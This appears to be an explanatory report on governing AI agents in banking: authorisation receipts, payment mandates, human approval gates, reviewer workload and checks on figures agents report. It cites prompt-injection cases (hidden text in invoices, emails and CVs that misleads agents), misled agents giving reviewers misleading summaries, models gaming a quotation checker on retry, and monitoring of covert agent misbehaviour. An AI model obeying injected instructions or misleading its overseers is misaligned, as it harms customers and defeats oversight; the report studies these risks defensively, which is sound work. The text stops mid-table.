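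SAGE-Fin issues separate kinds of receipt for letting an agent make a statement to a customer, letting it execute an instruction, and putting a new policy into force. A receipt of one kind cannot be used in place of another. SAGE-Fin also issues receipts for progress, such as reserving part of a risk budget, but these permit none of those effects. In one test case, an agent had reserved budget for a trade in Apple shares, but SAGE-Fin rejected the trade because the evidence was stale, the proposal used language promising profit, and there were no risk controls.

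The system checks everything again when the agent uses the receipt. The authority available at that moment is

A = A_base ∧ A_coverage ∧ A_state ∧ A_regime

where ∧ means that the stricter limit wins. The four terms reflect the type of request, the missing evidence, the current state of the account and market, and an optional statistical estimate of market stress. The request must stay within both A and the limit on the receipt. Because the strictest term wins, a strong trading signal can't make up for a missing risk check, as it could if the system added up a score.

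The same approach applies to policy changes. If a manager tells an agent to "block strategies when drawdown exceeds five percent" (a fall from a peak), the instruction leaves out the period, the data source and how to reverse a false alarm. SAGE-Fin treats it as a proposal. Someone has to turn it into a fixed rule, test it on prepared cases, run it without enforcement and get its owner's approval before it can block anything.

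For the rent, an execution receipt would cover a payment of £1,150 to the landlord's account number. If a fraudulent email led the agent to change the number, the receipt would no longer match the payment. But the prototype keeps no record of used receipts, a gap that Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Until the receipt expired, the agent could present it again and pay the rent twice. To prevent this, a bank would have to mark the receipt as used in the same step that sends the payment.

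Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases with the correct decisions and ran five versions of the rules on them, without using a language model. The full rules reject 587 of the cases. Three simpler versions, such as a fixed checklist, approved about half of those 587. A version that checked receipts only when issuing them approved 61. The full version approved none, which was inevitable because the same people wrote the rules and the answers. The 61 approvals are more informative because they show how much difference a second check at the moment of use can make, at least in a test set designed to include cases that such a check would catch. A separate prototype made the same decision as the full rules in all 616 cases.

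The part of SAGE-Fin that checks replies to customers has also handled real requests at an unnamed digital-asset platform. An operational team that had not built it reviewed it very favourably, and users were positive. But Tang and colleagues give no figures for errors prevented or good replies blocked. The parts that control trades and policies have run only as prototypes. Three failures, including the fee quote, illustrate the problem, but they occurred in the platform's earlier system and are not errors that SAGE-Fin stopped.

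### What authorisation limits when an agent has been misled

The hidden instruction in the credit memo example is a prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and the model treats the text as an instruction. The attack works because the model can't reliably distinguish its instructions from the material it is working on. The attacker only needs a way to get a document to the agent, not access to the bank's systems.

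Authorisation doesn't depend on recognising such text. If an email leads the rent agent to issue an instruction to pay a new account, the policy engine will block it because the permission covers only existing payees. The engine never reads the email, so the email's wording can't affect the decision.

This protection stops only actions outside the agent's permissions. A misled agent can still pay the wrong person on the customer's list of payees, as happened in some of Yu and colleagues' simulated attacks. It can put confidential details in the reference field of a permitted payment. It can also give the customer false information without calling any tool, unless the bank checks replies as SAGE-Fin does. If a person has to approve the payment, the agent can give that person a misleading summary.

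Tighter permissions reduce these risks but make the agent less useful. Tallam cites results for CaMeL, an earlier defence that takes the agent's plan only from the user's request, so that untrusted documents can't change it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that includes banking, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam argues that the real loss is smaller, because no regulated firm would deploy the undefended agent. This argument is fair for agents that move money, but the bank would still have to help the customers whose requests fail.

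### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. They had prepared for months, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), which summarises the firm's initial report. The FBI blamed North Korea, but the sister of the country's leader rejected the accusation.

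In June, a Binance engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a "coding assignment" that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices. On one of these they found a permission to deploy software on Binance's systems.

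Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* reports that the program gave them access to the internal service that signs cryptocurrency transactions, and that they took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes. They also took more than 18,000 bitcoins. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

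Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). It isn't clear from this whether the attackers misled the tool with prompt injection or just used it from an employee's computer. If they just used it, a filter for malicious text would not have helped, and an identity check might not have either, because the tool and the employee's account were both genuine.

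Limits on what the tool could reach would have been more useful. One engineer's AI tool should not be able to help take over two colleagues' computers. Ori Segal, head of the security firm Cybore, pointed to reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, summarising an article in The Jerusalem Post. Segal thought using the victim's own AI tool was new, but said the other steps didn't require a language model.

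A deployment permission that lasted an hour would have expired long before 29 October. The attackers might have renewed it from the engineer's computer, but only by passing another check. A withdrawal cap inside the signing service could have limited the loss even after every earlier control had failed. It is unclear what caps Binance had.

Fakti.bg reports that the attackers also used a feature of the Ethereum network that let them keep moving funds after Binance had halted withdrawals. A bank could face a similar problem if it suspended an agent that already held valid permits. To prevent this, the payments system has to check that a permit is still valid when it receives the payment, as SAGE-Fin does with its receipts. Binance has since rebuilt the affected wallet system, its internal AI tools and its access controls.

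### Verifying a customer's own agent

A customer may use a technology company's agent instead of the bank's own, in which case the bank controls neither the model nor its instructions. If the customer gives the agent their password, the bank can't tell the agent from the customer, and the agent can do anything the customer can.

A safer arrangement gives the agent its own identity and a mandate, which is a digitally signed record of what the customer allows it to do. When the agent requests a payment, the bank can check that the customer signed the mandate, that the mandate names this agent, and that the payment is within the mandate's limits. The bank also has to check that the mandate hasn't expired and the customer hasn't withdrawn it. After that, the bank can run its usual fraud checks and treat the agent like any other outsider making a request.

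Google published a design of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. If the customer is present, the agent assembles a purchase and the customer signs a "cart mandate" covering the exact items and price. If the customer will be absent, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent may buy once those conditions are met. A separate "payment mandate", sent to the card network and the customer's bank, records that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

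Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has agents sign their web requests so that merchants can distinguish approved agents from other automated traffic. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in September 2025, can use a payment token that works only for one merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. These limits apply least privilege to shopping, so a thief who stole the token could not spend it at another merchant.

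These protocols began with purchases from merchants, and the first version of AP2 concentrated on cards. But a private landlord who is paid by bank transfer has no checkout page and probably no software to verify an agent. The UK's variable recurring payments are closer to what the rent agent needs. The customer approves limits once, such as a maximum per payment and per month, and an authorised company can then start payments within them. However, variable recurring payments don't include a check on why an AI agent chose a particular payment.

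### Consent and liability

A signature shows that someone used the customer's key to approve a mandate, but not that the customer understood it. Someone who signs "pay my household bills, up to £2,000 a month" may not expect the agent to switch energy supplier and pay a £300 deposit, even though the payment is within the limit. Narrower mandates would avoid some disputes over payments like this, but the agent would have to ask for approval more often, and customers who get too many requests may approve them without reading.

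UK banks must refund unauthorised payments. Since October 2024, they have also had to reimburse most consumers who were tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster in the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The reimbursement rule was written for cases where the fraudster deceives a person. If a fake invoice deceives the customer's agent instead, the customer may never see it, and the bank could argue that neither rule applies because the payment was within the mandate and no person was deceived.

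The company that supplied the agent may also be at fault, for example because it failed to protect the agent against prompt injection. Mandates can help show which party made the mistake, but they don't determine who pays. The FCA's planned framework for agentic finance may eventually settle that. In the meantime, a bank can avoid many of these disputes by asking customers to confirm each new payee in its own app, where it controls what they see before they agree.

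## Human approval of high-risk actions

An approval gate holds an action until an authorised person approves it. For example, a payment to a new payee waits until the customer confirms the payee in the bank's app. Banks also use their own staff as approvers, because a payment can be within an agent's permissions and still be a mistake.

### One payment through an approval gate

Suppose a bank's agent prepares payments for business customers. It reads invoices, matches them to orders and proposes payments. One invoice is for £48,000, from a supplier whose bank details changed last week. A gate might handle it like this:

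1. The policy engine compares the proposed payment with the bank's triggers. The amount is above £25,000 and the details changed within the last 30 days, so a person has to approve it. The FSB's final guidance recommends risk-based triggers of this kind, as CNA reported.
2. The engine stores the exact instruction and puts the case in a queue. The agent can work on other invoices, but it holds no credential that would release this payment.
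3. A payments officer opens the case and sees the amount, the old and new account numbers, the invoice, and the reason the payment needs approval.
4. The officer approves or rejects the payment using their own login and a second factor. The software checks that this officer may approve £48,000.
5. The payments system sends the stored instruction once, and only if the approval matches it and hasn't expired.
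6. The log links the instruction, what the officer saw, the decision and the payment.

The officer's decision in step 3 depends heavily on the information shown. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse, because the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

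Hossain and colleagues propose showing the reviewer the user's original restriction, the exact action, and one statement of what the action would do given the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. This information should come from a trusted record, not the agent's own description. For the £48,000 payment, "this account number came from an email eight days ago" is more useful than "payment to regular supplier".

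### How an approval can go wrong

An agent may treat an informal remark as approval. Suppose an agent has a written instruction to "get approval before paying," and a colleague writes in the case notes, "Spoke to Priya, she's happy with this one." The agent could take the note as permission to pay, even though Priya may have meant the amount and known nothing about the new bank details.

Only an authenticated approval record should count, as in the credit memo workflow of Szpruch and colleagues. Priya therefore has to enter her decision herself, even if she did approve the payment aloud. Staff in a hurry will want an exception for cases like this, but any exception that relies on the agent's reading of a note brings the problem back.

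The action can also change between approval and execution. Suppose the officer approves the payment, the payments system times out, and the agent builds the instruction again. Meanwhile, somebody has edited the supplier's record, so the new instruction contains a different account number. The log would show a valid approval followed by a payment of £48,000 to the same supplier name.

To catch changes made after approval, the software can compute a cryptographic hash of the payment instruction, a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of the instruction changes. The approval record includes the fingerprint, and the payments system recomputes it before sending the money. If the two fingerprints differ, the payment goes back for review. It is safer still for the system to send the stored copy of the approved payment, so that the agent never resubmits it.

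A fingerprint protects only what the instruction contains. If the instruction is "pay supplier 4471" and the payments system looks up the account number later, the fingerprint will still match after someone edits the supplier's record, so the instruction has to contain the account number. Likewise, permission to send report.csv has to cover the file's contents as well as its name.

A payment can also become wrong after approval even if its details stay the same. For example, the supplier might report at 10:30 that someone has hacked its email. An approval, like other permissions, should therefore expire quickly and be checked again when it is used.

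### Dual authorisation

Dual authorisation requires two people to approve the same action, so that one dishonest, careless or deceived person can't release money alone. Banks used it long before AI. It applies separation of privilege, another security principle that Tallam takes from Saltzer and Schroeder.

Both approvals for an agent's payment should carry the same fingerprint, and the software should check that they come from different people. The agent can't be an approver, and the person who gave it the task shouldn't be one either, because that person already wants the payment to go through.

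Suppose two officers must both approve a payment, and each misses 20% of bad payments and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad payments will get through, but 19% of good ones will be blocked. In practice their mistakes are likely to overlap, because two officers who read the same forged invoice may both believe it, and an officer who can see a colleague's approval may rely on it. A second officer would help more if they didn't see the first decision and phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

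### Deciding what needs approval

Szpruch and colleagues assign each use of an agent to a risk tier, which determines how strong its controls must be. The tier depends on five factors: agency (autonomy), authority (permissions), impact (the harm a failure would cause), exposure (contact with the outside world, including the scale of use) and recoverability (how easily the firm can detect, contain and reverse a failure). The same factors determine whether a new workflow can inherit existing approvals.

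Authority and impact matter most, and the other three dimensions can make the risk worse. The payments agent is high-risk on nearly all five dimensions. It can commit money, it reads documents that outsiders write, and the bank may not get a wrong payment back. Szpruch and colleagues give no formula for combining the dimensions, so two banks could reasonably put the same agent in different tiers.

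| Tier | What the agent does | Examples | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Drafts and recommends, with no side effects | Summaries, internal search | Review consequential steps before acting |
| 2. Bounded workflow | Takes several steps within fixed limits, with reversible actions | Document processing, internal automation | Approve changes to records and external actions, unless an equivalent control does so |
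| 3. High-impact execution | Influences or carries out actions with material consequences | Credit decision support, external communications | Handle exceptions and some required approvals, while software enforces most rules |
| 4. Critical autonomous system | Commits the firm, perhaps irreversibly | Autonomous transactions, infrastructure control | Separate approval of critical actions, by two independent approvers where appropriate |

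A tier applies to a whole use of an agent, so a bank can't use it to decide which of 2,000 payments need human approval. The bank also needs triggers for individual actions, such as the amount or a recent change of bank details. A £40 payment to a supplier used for ten years may not need approval, even though the agent proposing it is in Tier 4.

The requirements for Tier 4 conflict. Szpruch and colleagues tell banks to assume "minimal opportunity for timely human intervention", but they also want critical actions to have separate approval and, where appropriate, dual approval. People can approve an action in time only if the agent can wait for them, and in that case they also have plenty of opportunity to intervene.

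Their wording requires approval and execution to be separate across "independent roles or control points", and a control point can be software. A bank could therefore divide Tier 4 actions according to whether they can wait. A £2 million supplier payment can wait an hour for two officers to approve it. An order to hedge a fast-moving market position can't wait that long, so people would have to approve limits in advance, and an independent program would check each order against them. That may be a sound control, but the bank shouldn't describe it to its supervisor as human approval of each order.

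### How many reviewers a gate needs

Suppose the payments agent proposes 2,000 payments an hour and 3% need approval. Reviewers then receive 60 cases an hour. At four minutes each, these take 240 minutes, enough to occupy four people without a break. Five reviewers would each be busy 80% of the time.

Some cases still have to wait because they don't arrive evenly. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, treats cases awaiting review as a queue of the kind engineers use to plan call centres. If arrivals and review times are both random, the mean wait before a review starts is

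W = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers (5), μ is how many cases each can finish in an hour (15), and λ is how many arrive in an hour (60). P is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy, which the standard Erlang C formula puts at about 55%. The average wait for a reviewer, W, is then 0.55/15 of an hour, or about 2.2 minutes. Including the review, the average payment waits a little over six minutes for a decision. About one case in 20 waits more than ten minutes before a reviewer opens it.

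| Payments needing approval | Cases per hour | Reviewers | Time busy | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60 | 5 | 80% | 2.2 minutes |
| 3.5% | 70 | 5 | 93% | 10 minutes |
| 4.5% | 90 | 5 | Over capacity | Keeps growing |
| 15% | 300 | 25 | 80% | 10 seconds |

Requiring approval for slightly more payments can overwhelm a team of reviewers. Ten more cases an hour raise the mean wait from about two minutes to ten. If 15% of payments need approval, the bank needs 25 reviewers, each busy 80% of the time. The wait is then very short because one of the 25 is usually free, but the bank pays five times as many salaries. Dual authorisation would double the work.

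Five reviewers can finish at most 75 cases an hour. If 90 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by about 15 an hour and reaches 120 by the end of an eight-hour shift. The last case in the queue then waits another 96 minutes. Under that pressure, reviewers will probably hurry. The formula doesn't account for this or for reviewers' accuracy. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the same kind of congestion, but it assumes perfect reviewers and leaves fatigue to future research.

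The bank has to decide in advance what happens to cases no reviewer reaches. *SARC* requires the system to deny an action if no reviewer can deal with it while it can still be reversed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's workload and, when the cap is exceeded, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding staff. Slowing the agent is usually the cheapest option, and most suppliers can wait an extra hour.

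With denial by default, someone could hold up payments to honest suppliers by flooding the queue with invoices that trigger reviews. But approval by default would be much worse, because a fraudster could get a payment through by keeping the reviewers busy.

Reviewing and correcting an agent's work can also take longer than doing the work by hand. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can stabilise an overloaded workflow only if review time, plus the expected time spent fixing errors that reviewers miss, is less than the time the task takes manually. Suppose an employee could prepare a complicated payment in five minutes, while reviewing the agent's version takes four. If 2% of the reviewed payments still go wrong and each takes an hour to fix, corrections add an average of 1.2 minutes per payment, bringing the total to 5.2 minutes.

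### Whether reviewers catch bad actions

Even with enough reviewers, an approval step protects the bank only if they reject bad payments. Recent experiments cast doubt on whether they will, although none tested bank staff reviewing payments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an AI agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

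Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with automated checks, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people stop reading after dozens of harmless requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, but reviewers get little practice at refusing.

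Reviewers do better when they have more information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's policy. They divided the volunteers equally among four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
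| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The original policy and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two screens could be chance, and for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers wrongly approved 7 out of 30 with each screen. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They were probably also more alert than they would be in a real payments queue, where nearly every case is legitimate, because judging actions was their whole task and half of the actions were bad.

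These decisions took well under a minute. If the bank's officers spent 40 seconds on each case instead of four minutes, one person could handle all 60 cases an hour. A manager could then cut four jobs without changing the written policy. Recording how long officers spend on each case would reveal the shorter reviews.

People may also approve an action because it looks helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of these seven. In another group, a language model screened the actions first and referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46%.

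A third group of participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, and participants could follow their own preferences, whereas a bank officer has to apply the bank's policy. But managers who write an agent's triggers may also choose "ask" because it seems cautious and postpones a difficult decision, and this would give reviewers more work.

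An agent under an attacker's control can also mislead the person it works for. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that attackers had manipulated. One agent, for example, favoured a job applicant because of a note hidden in the CV. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and only 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident about spotting AI risks. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. Warnings often increased trust in the agent. The effective warnings interrupted people and were easy to verify.

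Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that the annotators who were most sceptical of AI changed more correct answers, but were more accurate overall because they left fewer errors in place. This suggests that refusing a payment at an approval gate should take no more effort than approving it. A bank encourages approvals if its officers have to write a paragraph to refuse a payment but can approve it with one click.

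Bank staff may perform better than the people in these studies. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Five of the nine studies that found bias used online workers with little stake in the task, whereas an experienced officer who will have to explain a £48,000 loss has more reason to read the invoice.

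Experience doesn't prevent fatigue, however. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each extra request uses up the reviewer's attention and makes a careless approval more likely. In its model, safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its risky actions to a person. A bank that adds another approval trigger after every incident could therefore make human approval less effective.

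A bank can test for rubber-stamping by planting flawed cases in its reviewers' queue, but this gives only a rough measure of their performance. If officers catch 45 of 50 planted cases, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The planted cases should also resemble current frauds, because officers who catch a misspelt supplier name may still miss a well-forged invoice. The software must prevent the test payments from ever leaving the bank.

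### Alternatives to reviewing every case

Under batch approval, one person approves a group of actions together. Some evidence suggests that people look harder at a plan than at a single step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But they may reject many of those plans because they want different work done, not because the plans are dangerous.

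An officer approving a batch of payments can easily miss one bad item. Spending ten minutes on 200 payments leaves three seconds for each. Batch approval works best when the payments should closely match an earlier batch, as in a monthly payroll. The software can then show the officer only the new employees, changed accounts and unusual amounts. The approval should be tied to a hash of the full list, so that adding a payment later requires another review.

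Random sampling rarely catches a particular bad payment, and it adds work. Reviewing 3% of the 1,940 payments an hour that meet no trigger would almost double the officers' workload. Sampling is more useful for estimating the error rate, although that takes a large sample. If officers found no errors in 300 randomly chosen payments, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 20 payments an hour. Sampling is still worth doing, because it's one of the few ways to discover that the triggers are missing bad payments.

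With delayed settlement, the bank accepts the payment but holds it for a fixed period before sending the money. The agent can move on to other work while the officer checks the payment or phones the supplier. The delay also lets the bank cancel an otherwise irreversible action, as Tier 4 requires. But it doesn't give the bank any more reviewers. If 90 cases an hour arrive and the team can handle 75, a one-hour delay gives the team more time at first, but the backlog still grows by 15 cases an hour.

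If a delayed payment goes out automatically unless someone objects, a busy team will let payments through without reviewing them. Delays are also unsuitable for market orders, or for a house purchase that has to complete by noon. UK banks may hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but they can't use that power to delay every payment an agent makes.

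The most promising alternative is to have a model screen cases before people see them. In Anthropic's experiment, its screening model blocked 89% of dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the model with synthetic attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the model blocked in the experiment with testers, so readers can't tell from the 89% how much legitimate work such a screen would interrupt.

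Screening also lets reviewers concentrate on fewer cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which referring selected cases to people caught about 15% more misbehaviour than spreading the same oversight across all cases, at a false alarm rate of 1%. This is only one comparison, of covert misbehaviour by AI agents, and the result may not hold for payments fraud.

Suppose two of the 2,000 payments an hour are fraudulent, and the screen catches 89% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of good payments. Officers would receive about 22 cases an hour instead of 60, but roughly 20 would be false alarms. If the officers approved a quarter of the frauds that reached them, as reviewers did with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, the bank would stop only about two thirds of all frauds, compared with the 89% that the screen flagged.

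A bank could reduce this loss by making some refusals final. Anthropic's screen is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the firm. A bank could refuse payments to sanctioned accounts in the same way, with a fixed rule instead of a model. For less clear cases, it could block the payment by default and require a second officer to agree before anyone overrides the screen.

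These results don't justify removing people from the most serious decisions. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six that the model missed, but the model and the testers together missed 110. For high-stakes changes to the systems that run a business, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

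## Verifying the numbers an agent uses and reports

An officer can read a credit memo carefully and still approve a bad loan if one of its ratios is wrong. Permissions, rules on the order of steps and approval gates do little to prevent this, because an authorised agent can follow all of them and still report a wrong number. A bank needs software that checks the figures to catch such errors.

In the credit memo example of Szpruch and colleagues, the agent counts some earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82. This ratio compares a company's earnings, usually measured as EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), with the interest it owes.

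Suppose the borrower, Company A, has EBITDA of £18.2 million and interest of £10 million, so its coverage is 1.82. The loan's covenant, a condition the borrower has to keep meeting, requires coverage of at least 2.0, so Company A fails. But if the agent counts £10 million of earnings twice, EBITDA becomes £28.2 million, coverage becomes 2.82, and the company appears to pass.

### Why a model-based check can miss the error

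A second language model may accept 2.82, because it is an ordinary value for a healthy company and the memo's conclusion follows from it. To catch the error, the model would have to recalculate EBITDA from the accounts and find that part of it was counted twice.

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model as a judge of 357 answers from financial agents, 190 of which were wrong. The judge read each question and the full record of the agent's work but accepted 120 of the wrong answers. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with a simple prompt, so a stronger judge would probably catch more.

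Judges can also flag correct figures as wrong. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave fourteen models the financial statements of 43 large US companies, some intact and some with one altered number. Nine models flagged at least 95% of the intact statements as wrong, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged every one. The test's design contributed to this, because the statements left out some lines and the prompt listed simplified totals to check. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added up the current assets shown and treated the missing $16.8 billion as an error. A bank could get the same false alarms if its judge receives extracts instead of full accounts.

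Model-based judges do better at some tasks. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), a weighted combination of judges agreed with human graders about 89% to 90% of the time on answers about US company filings. That level of agreement is useful for comparing models, but disagreement on about one answer in ten is too much for a covenant test.

### The stages of a numeric check

A more reliable check has five stages:

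1. The agent extracts each figure with its source, unit, currency and period. For example, it might return "operating profit, £12.0 million, year to 31 December 2025, page 41", along with the exact line from the accounts.
2. Software retrieves the authoritative value from a controlled register, a database that the agent can read but not change.
3. Ordinary code recomputes any total or ratio, using the register's values and a formula the bank has approved.
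4. The software compares the agent's figure with the result, within a stated tolerance.
5. If the two match, the run continues. If they differ, the software blocks the figure. If it can't find an authoritative value, it escalates the case to a person.

Asking for a source at the first stage exposes many errors, but a model can quote a document accurately and still give a wrong answer. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models that a bank could run on its own hardware. Each model had to name the page and quote the text containing the number. A program then checked that the quotation was on that page and included the number.

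Depending on the model and set-up, between 16 and 167 of every 1,000 answers were wrong but passed the checker. In the basic set-up, 57% of these errors had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column. One model quoted the correct line about Bank of America's derivatives but took −2,874 from one column instead of 3,145 from the next. Nandula suggests that a stronger checker could also require the column heading and the statement of units. A bank should require both, because reading thousands as millions makes a figure 1,000 times too large.

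The second stage depends on what the register contains. *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (2026) describes gaps in structured datasets of US annual reports that affect over 70% of firms. Figures for private borrowers are even harder to check, because the bank's register may hold only what an employee typed in from the same accounts the agent read. Comparing the agent's figures with the register can then catch a misread figure, but it can't show that the accounts are right.

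At the third stage, the formula has to come from a source other than the agent. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) takes it from the question, the calculation rules that companies file with their accounts, a list of standard definitions, or the text of the filing. If none of these gives a complete formula, the system returns no verdict.

The tolerance should allow only for rounding. Hall and colleagues use half a unit in the last reported place, so a figure of £18.2 million may differ from the register by at most £0.05 million. A percentage tolerance is riskier, since 1% would allow an error of £20 million on a £2 billion balance. The tolerance also mustn't loosen the covenant. Coverage of 1.996 rounds to 2.00 but is still below the 2.0 minimum, so the software should test the unrounded ratio unless the loan agreement allows rounding.

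Finally, the bank has to decide whether an agent may try again after a failed check. Nandula told each model which check it had failed and allowed one retry. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed didn't fall for any model and rose significantly for four of the ten. A model can pass the second time by quoting a line that happens to contain its wrong number. Retrying is safer when the software compares the answer with values from a register, because changing the quotation won't help a wrong answer pass.

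### When recomputation repeats the error

Suppose Company A's accounts show earnings of £10.0 million for one division, £8.2 million for the other, and £18.2 million for the group. The agent adds the larger division's earnings to the group total and gets £28.2 million. If the bank's software takes that figure from the agent and divides it by £10 million, it also gets 2.82, so the check passes and the log shows that a deterministic check confirmed a wrong number.

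Szpruch and colleagues write that deterministic recomputation catches such errors. It catches this one only if the calculator computes EBITDA from the accounts instead of accepting the agent's total.

Reconciliation does this by calculating the same amount another way. The accounts show net profit of £1.5 million, tax of £0.5 million, interest of £10.0 million, and depreciation and amortisation of £6.2 million. EBITDA is the sum of these, £18.2 million. The agent's figure is £10.0 million too high, which is exactly what the larger division earned, so a reviewer can quickly see where the mistake came from.

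The figures used for reconciliation have to come from the accounts, because if the agent supplied them, it could make the same mistake in both places. Reconciliation also won't catch the error if Company A's own accounts count the earnings twice throughout; finding that is its auditors' job.

A bank can also check an agent's figures against accounting identities, equations that must hold in any correct set of accounts, such as the definition of EBITDA or the rule that assets equal liabilities plus equity. Each identity tests only the figures in it. The rule about assets wouldn't catch the double count, because EBITDA isn't part of it.

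Panda measured how many errors such rules catch. A program that checked 15 relationships caught 52.8% of 1,942 altered sets of statements. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements but only 14% of errors in comparisons with the previous year. It raised no false alarms, partly because Panda had chosen relationships that held in the intact statements. With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every intact set. Some of the added rules were not generally true, such as one that treated capital expenditure as all of a company's investing cash flow. Adding rules therefore helps only if they apply to the company.

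### How often models get financial figures wrong

*FinStructBench*, a 2026 working paper by Sudjianto and Lau, tested two models on 454 questions about bank documents such as stress tests and capital reports. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 58% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 65%. The newer model was 20 percentage points better at calculation but no better at questions that required listing every matching item or combining several tables.

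A direct lookup in the structured data behind the questions inevitably scored 100%, because the answers came from the same data. Sudjianto also co-wrote the framework of Szpruch and colleagues, which recommends registers for exact values. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, so the scores are best treated as a starting point.

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents answered 540 questions about US filings on company accounts, executives' deferred pay and investment managers' shareholdings. The researchers checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it meant what the agent said it meant.

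Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of failing claims passed the first check and failed the second. GPT-6 Astra answered that the Point72 group held 256 shares in the games company Take-Two. That number was in a filing, but it was one member firm's holding, and the group held 2,854,645. Claude Opus 5.5 read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million".

These percentages are shares of the failures, not overall error rates, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose filings with traps. The agents could also run only a limited number of searches, and in a separate test, the same number found all the necessary evidence for only 57% of the questions. But ordinary software already did the arithmetic, so code execution alone would not have prevented these errors.

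Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they traced each of 190 wrong answers to its first cause. In 76% of cases the evidence was missing or wrong, or didn't support the answer, and in 17% the agent used the wrong definition or method. Only two errors (1%) were in arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. One agent looked in the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. A language model assigned the causes and nobody checked them by hand, so the shares are approximate.

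Models do much better when they are given the right table. Hall and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to calculate 600 subtotals from company accounts, and it got all but three right.

| Work | Date | Models | Result |
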